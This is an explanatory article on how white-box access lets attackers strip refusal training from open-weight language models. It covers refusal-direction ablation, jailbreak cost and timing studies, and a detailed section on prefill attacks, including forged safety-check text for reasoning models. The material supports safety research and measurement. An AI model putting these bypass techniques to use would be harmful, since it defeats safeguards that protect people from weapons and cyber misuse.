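# White-box access and the removal of refusals from language models

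## What refusal training does, and the levels of access an attacker can have

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. It is part of post-training, the last stage of development, in which a developer turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Companies rely on refusals to keep chat models from helping with weapons, break-ins or fraud.

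How hard it is to get past a refusal depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. When a model is available only through its provider's servers, an ordinary user can only send prompts and read answers, which researchers call black-box access. White-box access means being able to read and change the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) and the quantities it computes while producing an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove once a model's weights are public. This is because of how a model produces text and which parts of that process refusal training changes.

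### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Its vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. A 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds.

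Inside each round, the model first replaces every token with a vector, a list of 2,880 numbers in the case of gpt-oss-120b. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 in that model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$ as $x_i^{(l)}$. Each layer makes two additions to it:

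$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP step, a small neural network, works on one token's vector at a time. Each step adds its output to the vector, and researchers call this running total, which every layer reads from, the residual stream. Its value for a particular token at a particular layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score $z_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

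Unlike activations, which change with every prompt, the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights, which fit in a file of about 61 gigabytes. Anyone with that file has the complete model and can run it on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Developers use gradients to set a model's weights. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which a small change to the weights, or to the inputs, increases that quantity most. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the quantity is the model's error in predicting the next token of real text, $-\log p(\text{actual next token})$. The training program repeatedly computes the gradient of that error and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b on trillions of tokens, using 2.1 million processor-hours.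 Most of what a model can tell a user about chemistry, law or software enters the weights at this stage. The same method gives the gradient of other quantities, including the probability of a compliant answer to a harmful request, but computing it directly requires the weights and the activations.

### How a pretrained model comes to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained continues a question with whatever text would plausibly follow it, which might be an answer or might be more questions. To turn it into a chat model, developers train it further on conversations formatted with a template, whose markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. During this training, the model also learns to refuse some requests.

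Developers can train models to refuse in several ways. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three on models of 8 to 9 billion weights: training on example responses, training on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision, and preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one. The method changed how the models computed a refusal. None achieved all three of the researchers' goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse with a reasoning-based method. It has also tried a different training goal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), its researchers argued that training based on the intent behind a prompt is brittle, since users can disguise intent, and proposed rewarding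 the most helpful output that stays within policy.

The usual refusal is a stock apology followed by a statement of inability. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes fine-tuning models (training them further) to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal, a fixed but irrelevant sentence, or a safety response written for the particular prompt. Learning the fixed refusal looked much like learning the irrelevant sentence. The paper concludes that refusal is a special case at the edge of the model's behaviour, with little support from its broader command of language. The models tested had 7 and 8 billion weights, and larger models with reasoning-based refusals may differ.

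On the evidence so far, refusal training mostly changes whether a model answers and leaves in place what it learned in pretraining. The most direct support comes from removing refusals. Arditi and colleagues did this in 13 open models from 2024 and earlier, the largest with 72 billion weights, by deleting one direction from the residual stream. This edit supplies no examples of harmful answers, so the content of the answers that followed must already have been in the weights. OpenAI reports something similar for its newer models. It says an extra round of training that rewards compliance with unsafe prompts is "highly effective" at producing a "helpful-only" version, and it makes such versions to test what its models can do.

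A third result separates recognising a harmful request from refusing it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three code-writing models on harmful material until they complied with nearly everything. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 benign ones. In the later layers the probe still scored above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal that marks a request as harmful had survived, and what had gone was its link to the refusal. (This says nothing about how much dangerous knowledge the models held, only that they had not lost the distinction.)

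Refusal training tends to leave a model's knowledge and abilities in place, but it can damage them, and the order of training matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to decline both unsafe questions and questions they could not answer. When safety training came second, general ability and factual accuracy held up. When it came first, both fell substantially. The researchers suspect that training in this order suppressed responses broadly, which would mean the models had learned to decline too often rather than lost the facts.

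A developer can also keep some knowledge out of a model from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, contrasts teaching a capable model to decline with filtering the pretraining data so that the capability never forms. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss, removing material on hazardous biology in particular before pretraining. Removing the refusals from such a model does not give it the missing knowledge, although an attacker may be able to supply that knowledge by other means, such as a search tool.

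### What an attacker can reach

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort the access given to outside safety testers into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Slightly finer levels are more useful for describing an attacker's access. The three middle levels below make up deep API access, meaning access to a hosted model that goes beyond prompting.

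| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Answers, sometimes the model's reasoning | The prompt, and the number of tries | Input and output classifiers, monitoring, account bans, patches |
| Sampling and token probabilities | Also the probabilities of candidate tokens | How the program picks each token | All of the above, and how much detail to return |
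| Prefilling | The continuation of a chosen opening | The first words of the answer | All of the above, and whether to allow prefilling |
| Fine-tuning service | The behaviour of a private, retrained copy | The weights, indirectly, through training examples | All of the above, and which examples to accept |
| Full weights | Weights, activations and gradients | All of them | Nothing technical |

At the access level in the top row of the table, refusal training is one safeguard among several. A provider can run classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs, and can monitor the model's chain of thought or internal activations. It can also log suspicious use, close accounts, and fix a weakness for every user at once. None of these safeguards is completely reliable, and Bengio and colleagues note that filters need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.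 But an attacker who gets past the refusal still has to evade the other safeguards while being monitored.

An attacker who sees only a model's answers learns from a refusal only that the attempt failed. Token probabilities also show whether a compliant opening was nearly as likely as the refusal or a million times less likely, so the attacker can tell whether a change of wording helped. Charnock and colleagues also point to work that recovered details of a model's architecture from the probabilities its provider returned.

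Prefilling means fixing the first words of the model's answer so that it continues from there. Charnock and colleagues don't include it in their table of access methods, but it belongs here because it lets an attacker write part of the model's turn without changing any weights. The model generates each new token based on the text so far, which contains no record of who wrote the opening.

With a fine-tuning service, the attacker can begin to change the weights, but only indirectly. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can use the resulting copy but never receives its weights. Charnock and colleagues list *unfiltered* fine-tuning as a distinct privilege for testers, because a provider can refuse training data that looks harmful. The provider can also keep running its classifiers on the retrained copy's outputs.

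An attacker who has the full weights can run the model on private hardware, without the provider's classifiers and with no logs or account for anyone to inspect. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that after release it can neither add protections nor revoke access, and that companies building on the model may need to recreate the protections in OpenAI's own products. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual misusers, but copies persist and no one can force an update on them. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights, which the attacker can modify.

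Someone who steals a hosted model's weights is in the same position. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

### Attack success rate and its traps

Researchers usually score attacks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer judged harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

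$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\,\big]$$

where $q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on try $t$, $K_i$ is the number of tries, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for success. Nearly everything that goes wrong does so in $J$ or in $K_i$.

The simplest way to judge whether an attack worked is to search the answer for stock refusal phrases and count their absence as success. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack, which translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the phrase search, but in 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers just translated the request back into English. The phrase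 search can also overstate the success of attacks on weights, because a model damaged by clumsy retraining may produce nonsense that contains no refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by adding a second score, from a classifier that checks for harmful content.

The stricter judge used a published rubric:

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as success, so the two ratings had to add up to at least 7, and a vague answer failed even if its tone was willing. Even this score measures the quality of the text, not whether anyone could do harm with it.

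The number of tries can affect an attack's measured success rate as much as the choice of judge. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this to a 2023 comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new attack's score was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older attack's was based on a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to a 2023 model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with no attack. They counted 83% of the requests as successes, compared with 88% for the best of the specialised attacks in an earlier study that used a different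 judge.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with the older Llama 2. When they made each of 50 plain requests once, the model gave no successful answers. When they made each request 100 times, the model gave at least one successful answer to all 50 by the phrase search, to half by the stricter rubric, and to about 42% by an informal reading by hand. They take this as a hint that refusal training makes harmful answers improbable without ruling them out, but they add that it does not prove the underlying knowledge is still in the weights.

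Judges also err unevenly. If a judge catches a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that attackers truly beat half the time and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. One model measures 60% and the other 46%, purely because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. The requests can be at fault too. In one widely used set, only 1 of the 10 "political activities" prompts asked for something that clearly broke the provider's policy.

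An attack success rate doesn't show what resources the attacker used. Two attacks with the same number of tries can differ enormously in computing time, use of other models and the access they need. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against budget and reporting the access each attack requires.

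## What a safety margin would mean for a model's refusals

Engineers build structures to carry more than the load they expect. If a beam has to hold 10 tonnes and would fail at 50, its factor of safety is 5, and the spare strength covers poor steel, bad welds and mistaken estimates. The method works because the load doesn't depend on the design. Wind pushes no harder on a loose bolt than on a sound one, so an engineer can estimate the load from the worst storm in a century and build for several times that.

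Unlike a load on a bridge, someone seeking harmful help from a language model can try many approaches and keep whichever works, so the strength of the safeguards is the effort needed for the easiest successful attack. A model that resists 99 attacks out of 100 has a low average attack success rate, but an attacker can still use the one that works. Attackers also learn from experience. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two years of attacks by Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and reports that the team came up with more sophisticated attacks each time developers improved their safeguards. Anyone who finds a successful attack can also share it, whereas the collapse of one bridge leaves others of the same design standing.

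Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Leaderboard* that AI safeguards should have several failsafes, just as an aircraft can land safely after one engine fails. The comparison holds only in part. If two engines each fail once in 10,000 flights, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in 100 million. This multiplication doesn't work for two layers of safeguards, because an attacker looks for inputs that get past both at once. A second layer still helps, because an attack that has to beat both is usually harder to find.

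### The margin as extra cost

The safety margin of a model is how much more an attacker must spend to get harmful help from it than from the same model without safeguards. The comparison has to be with the same model, since running any model costs something and a weak model gives poor help however it was trained. When several people share an attack, the margin per person is roughly

$$M = \frac{F}{m} + \frac{u}{q} - c_0$$

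Here $F$ is the cost of finding a working attack, $m$ is the number of people who use it before it stops working, and $u$ is what each of them spends on using it, for example on retries, replacement accounts or rented processors. The variable $q$ is the quality of the answers as a fraction of the unsafeguarded model's, and $c_0$ is what one person would spend to get the same help from the unsafeguarded model.

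The formula is a simplification. Dividing by $q$ assumes that people can make up for worse answers by asking for more of them, and a novice who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one can't do that. The formula also uses money to represent everything else, including the risk of arrest.

The evidence on $q$ is discouraging for defenders. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards, and some earlier research found that jailbroken models gave worse answers, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the tax disappears as models become more capable, and they conclude that developers can't rely on it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, likewise says the institute's jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. If so, $q$ is close to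 1 for the strongest hosted models, and any margin has to come from the effort or expense of finding or using an attack.

### Margins in the refusals, the system and the knowledge

The extra effort an attacker needs can come from the model's refusals, from the system around the model, or from gaps in what the model knows. Results for a whole product combine the effects of the refusals and the surrounding system, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes it possible to examine the two separately for one family of models.

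OpenAI tested the models' resistance to jailbreaks without the full set of safeguards it uses in production. The attacks ran over several turns and adapted to the model's replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the family, did about as well as its recent predecessors, but OpenAI had added safeguards around it. New classifiers monitor Sol's activations on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Other software scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs, and further systems look for suspicious patterns across conversations. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

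The safety margin in the refusals themselves seems to have stayed about the same while OpenAI invested in the margin provided by the safeguards around them. This reading is tentative because OpenAI calls its jailbreak results directional rather than definitive. Blocking ten times more activity doesn't make a determined attacker's job ten times harder. OpenAI also concedes that the stricter safeguards hinder some harmless users.

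The third margin concerns knowledge the model never acquired. The fair comparison is with the same model trained on unfiltered data, and the margin is the extra effort an attacker needs to supply the missing knowledge. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful sources from the training data can keep a model from learning harmful capabilities while preserving benign ones, but says nobody yet knows how targeted or effective the technique can be in practice.

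An attacker who holds the weights can run the model outside the provider's system and, as AISI notes, can remove its refusals with few resources. The main remaining obstacle is then the knowledge the model lacks.

### Ten minutes, seven hours and "very fast"

AISI measures the first part of an attacker's effort, finding an attack, by timing its own experts as they look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many harmful requests to the same model. The best-known result compares two unnamed hosted systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. For the later system, experts had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took over 7 hours. The two attacks performed similarly, so the later system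 took about 40 times more expert effort to break.

The same report and Davies's talk give several other comparisons:

| What differs | Harder target | Easier target |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Kind of request, same model | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) |
| Provider, recent models | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |
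| Access | Hours (well-defended hosted models) | "Very fast" (open-weight models) |

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The last row has no number for open-weight models. The closest figure, from the published summary of Davies's talk, is that they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. That figure isn't in the transcript, so it is hard to know what it compares. Davies himself said only that his team had seen "much, much less progress" where attackers can change the weights directly.

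Tech Against Terrorism, a London research group, provides a rougher figure. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), the group found that safety measures could be stripped from leading models within three days, and all 13 stripped models then failed its tests. The newspaper doesn't say how many hours of work this took. The group wants developers to measure, before release, how hard each model is to strip, and to publish the result.

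AISI reported that attack times for open-weight models were similar to those for the less well-defended hosted models. Judged only by the expert time an attack takes, a poorly protected hosted model and a downloadable one can look equally weak, even though the hosted model's provider can still patch it and close accounts.

Making models more capable has not closed the gap. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan AI. Davies describes a slight positive trend, but capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2$ = 0.097). A 40-fold difference within six months must have come mostly from something else, and both AISI and Davies attribute it to deliberate investment in defences. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier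 to attack, for example if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not.

The competition tested models released by 2025 and covered many kinds of malicious request, not only biology. Even so, its result is hard to reconcile with the hope that models will become robust simply by understanding requests better.

### What expert hours leave out

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". One problem is that it depends on what the experts already know. The 10-minute attack was quick because someone had already found the weakness and made it public, and the 10 minutes do not include that person's work. Once the 7-hour jailbreak becomes public, the next expert may need only minutes. Attack time therefore measures the effort of finding a weakness only when the attack is new.

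The attacker's skill also matters, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. A model's compliance may overstate the danger, since it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. In its broader comparisons, AISI requires answers nearly as accurate as those of an unsafeguarded model, which in effect fixes $q$ near 1.

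Measuring safety in expert hours also leaves out attacks in which machines do most of the searching. In February 2026, AISI described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Franco (2026) used an attacker model to write and revise prompts without a human expert. The strongest search got harmful answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the harmful goals tested. For the newer Claude Fable 5, the highest rate was 6.1%. Across the whole test, a panel confirmed 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5, and the attacker model found them within its first one or two revisions.

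Franco concludes that the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. This is true for an attacker with many goals, who will succeed at some of them. But an attack that works 6% of the time is far from universal, and someone with one particular goal would usually have failed.

Timings from 2026 are still in hours. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six hours for cyber safeguards and seven for biological ones don't show a trend, because the subjects differ.

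OpenAI reports running over 700,000 processor-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The security vendor Penligent, in its account of the system card, says AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those it received, and AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

Timm and colleagues, working with the nonprofit FAR.AI, measured the cost of the search in dollars instead. In July 2026, they ran 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques against four hosted models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five subject areas. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 combinations were universal, at an average cost of about $58 each. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 were universal, at about $278 each. None were universal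 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When an experienced attacker chose 500 combinations by hand, the counts rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, and stayed at zero for the other two.

A search that finds no jailbreak gives only a lower bound on the cost of finding one. At 95% confidence, 1,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3% per attempt. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either of the two stronger models in this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. It cautions that such figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. For the two weaker models, the true costs may be lower, because the automated judges missed 23.6% of real successes in a check against human labels.

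The two ways of measuring can give very different results for the same model. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI's experts found some within hours in the versions they tested before launch. Fixes that OpenAI made in between may explain part of the difference. But Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so their floor applies to only one search method, and a capable attacker could use another.

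### A worked example with invented figures

Hours and dollars of searching both measure $F$. An example with invented figures shows how much the other terms can matter.

Suppose an expert spends 40 hours, at $150 an hour, finding a universal jailbreak for a hosted model, and shares it with 20 people before the provider patches it. Each of the 20 spends $40 on usage, replacement accounts and repeated attempts. The jailbreak does not make the answers worse, and without safeguards the same help would have cost each person $10.

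Suppose someone spends $2,000 on labour and computing to edit an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses, then posts the edited copy. Eventually 10,000 people download it, and each spends $10 on rented processors, the same as running the original would have cost. The table also includes a variant of the first case in which the provider never patches the jailbreak, and the jailbreak also reaches 10,000 people.

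| Invented figures | Hosted model, patched | Hosted model, never patched | Edited open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding or making the attack, $F$ | $6,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| People who share it, $m$ | 20 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of using it, per person, $u$ | $40 | $40 | $10 |
| Total cost per person, $F/m + u$ | $340 | $40.60 | $10.20 |
| Cost without safeguards, $c_0$ | $10 | $10 | $10 |
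| Safety margin per person | $330 | $30.60 | $0.20 |

Finding the jailbreak costs only three times as much as making the edit, but the hosted model's margin per person is 1,650 times larger. Most of this difference comes from the patch, which limits the jailbreak to 20 people. The next 20 need a new one, which costs another $6,000 if it is equally hard to find. Without the patch, the hosted model's margin falls by more than 90%, and what remains is almost entirely the cost of accounts and retries.

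Making the edit more difficult raises the margin only a little. To give each downloader a margin of $330, the edit would have to cost $3.3 million, or 550 times as much as the jailbreak. A loss of quality raises the margin somewhat more. If the edited model's answers were only 80% as good, each person would spend $12.50 for the same help, and the margin would rise from $0.20 to $2.70. The difference between the two models is much smaller for a lone attacker who shares nothing, with a margin of $6,030 for the hosted model and $2,000 for the open one.

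Missing knowledge can add to the one-time cost that users share or to the cost for each user. Suppose the developer of the open-weight model had filtered its training data, and one person could restore the knowledge with $50,000 of further training and post the result. Shared among 10,000 people, that cost adds $5 per person. If instead every user had to spend $500 finding and checking the missing information, the margin would be about $500 per person, more than the hosted model's.

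## Prefilling: writing the first words of the model's answer

A refusal usually begins with the first words of the answer. In prefilling, the attacker writes those words and the model continues from them. The attack changes no weights and needs no gradients. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it. Users of some hosted models could too, including Anthropic's Claude until early 2026.

### Why the first words matter so much

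Let $x$ be a harmful request and $o$ a possible opening of the answer, $k$ tokens long. Because the model writes one token at a time, each conditional on everything before it, the chance of a harmful answer is a weighted average over all the openings the model might write:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid x)\;P(\text{harmful}\mid x,o)$$

Here $P(o\mid x)$ is the opening probability, the chance that the model starts its answer with $o$. The other factor is the follow-through probability, the chance that an answer starting with $o$ turns out harmful. For someone who can only send prompts, the chance of a harmful answer is the average of the follow-through probabilities, weighted by the opening probabilities. Prefilling a chosen opening changes that chance to the opening's follow-through probability, however unlikely the model was to write that opening on its own.

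Suppose, with invented numbers, that after refusal training a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beginning its answer to a harmful request by complying, and that 60% of the answers that begin this way are harmful. A user who repeats the plain request will get a harmful answer about once in 1,700 tries, while a user who prefills a compliant opening will get one 60% of the time. To protect against prefilling, training must also lower the chance that a harmful answer follows a compliant opening, for every such opening an attacker might try.

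Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that refusal training had mostly changed the opening probability. They compared chat models with the pretrained models underneath them, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each token, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the token is under distribution $P$ than under $Q$, and averages these logarithms over the tokens that $P$ would produce:

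$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chat model starts its answer with "I" 96% of the time and the pretrained model does so 5% of the time. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence is about 2.7. If the two probabilities were 30% and 28%, it would be about 0.001.

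Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken model write a harmful answer to each. They fed the same answers to the chat model and the pretrained model, and at every position $k$ they measured how much the two disagreed about the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the chat model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the pretrained model, and $y_{<k}$ the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. They measured the divergence for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and in both it was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. After those tokens, the chat model predicted the rest of the harmful answer much as the pretrained model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

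Two further experiments support their reading. In one, they prefilled the pretrained models, which had no refusal training, with stock refusal phrases. With the most effective phrase, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The pretrained models already rarely helped after an apology, so refusal training could make a model look safe just by making the apology likely. In the other, they prefilled the chat models with the first tokens of the harmful answers. As they added tokens, the success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

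Ordinary training is unlikely to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example responses don't naturally write ones that give half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises answers the model itself generates, so if those nearly always open with a refusal, training almost never produces a harmful continuation to penalise.

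Both models predate 2025 and had only 7 billion weights, so these measurements are historical. Newer evidence, covered below, suggests that the pattern still holds in some later models but that others resist simple prefills much better.

### 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) report what they describe as the largest study of prefilling to date. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers on 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 kinds of opening with five variants of each, for 115 tries per request. A second language model wrote most of the openings to fit each request.

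With that many tries, a high score could come from repetition alone, so the researchers also sent every request 115 times without a prefill. They counted an answer as a success only if two judge models rated it harmful and one of them scored its usefulness at 0.8 or more out of 1. Neither judge saw the prefilled text, so its wording could not itself count toward success.

For most of the large recent models, the best single kind of opening succeeded on anywhere from 74% of requests (GLM-4.7) to more than 90% (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct and gpt-oss-120b). When an attacker could use all 23 kinds, the rate was close to 100%, though it was 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant model.

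How much of this was due to prefilling depends on the model. Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most requests in the baseline, so the prefills made a large difference. But the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once without a prefill. Many smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, also complied often. Prefilling raised their compliance rates further, but there were few refusals left to remove.

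Larger models were no more robust to prefilling than smaller ones in the same family. In one family, the thinking versions of Qwen3 released in July 2025, the larger models were more vulnerable. The comparison could have missed a modest benefit of size, because it used the success rate for all 23 kinds of prefill together, which was near its maximum for most models.

The kind of opening mattered far more. Averaged over the six large recent models, a generic expression of willingness succeeded on 19.6% of requests. A willing opening that also named the topic of the request succeeded on 47.1%. The best kind, which placed the request in an invented context, succeeded on 73.7%. Openings that scrambled the text did badly.

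Tests that use one fixed prefill can report much lower success rates because they measure how likely the model is to follow through on a single opening. That opening is often of the weakest kind, since a phrase that fits every request can't mention the topic of any of them. A polite refusal or a harmless alternative can follow naturally from a bare "yes", but much less naturally from several words about the topic. A test may also allow only one try, whereas Struppek and colleagues allowed five for each kind of prefill. A low success rate with a fixed prefill is evidence that the model can recover from that phrase, but it is little evidence that the model can resist an attacker who tries others.

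Most of the study's requests needed general information and little reasoning, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct. They expect that most were, because the same models usually answer harmless questions accurately. Attackers who need specialised technical help may get worse results.

The researchers also compared the quality of prefilled answers with that of answers from copies of the same models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. A judge model preferred the prefilled answer in 86.9% of comparisons for gpt-oss-120b, but preferred the edited copy's answer in 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The safety margin formula adds lost answer quality to the attacker's cost, so prefilling seems to leave some margin on the Qwen3-Next models and less on gpt-oss-120b. The comparison is preliminary, and the judge rated clarity, completeness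 and depth rather than truth.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer, so an attacker can prefill either part. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically wrote the harmful material there and then often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, because the reasoning often contained well-organised instructions or working code. A user of a hosted service that hides the reasoning would see only the refusal, but someone who runs the weights can read the reasoning too.

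OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was harder to attack in this way. With all 23 kinds of opening placed in its reasoning, it gave harmful answers to only 25% of requests. It usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. The researchers then tried making the model skip its reasoning and, separately, writing an opening that imitated its usual safety check but approved the request. They tried a similar imitation on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

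| Model | Kind of prefill | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | All 23 kinds, in the reasoning | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | All 23 kinds, with the reasoning skipped | At least 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Imitation of its safety check | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Best of the 23 kinds | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | All 23 kinds | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Imitation of its safety check | 54.8% |
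| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Imitation, with the reasoning cut short | 83.8% |

Skipping the reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. This matters less for a request that only needs facts the model has memorised. The imitated safety check lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points, because the model still reasoned after it. The harmful answers it produced were also longer. The researchers say they made little effort to refine the imitated check.

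The safety check stopped most of the generic openings. But the check is also text that the model normally writes before its answer, and the answer depends on it just as it would on an opening sentence, so whoever writes the check can change the result. A defence of this kind works well as long as the attacker can't write in the model's turn.

### Forcing the form of the answer

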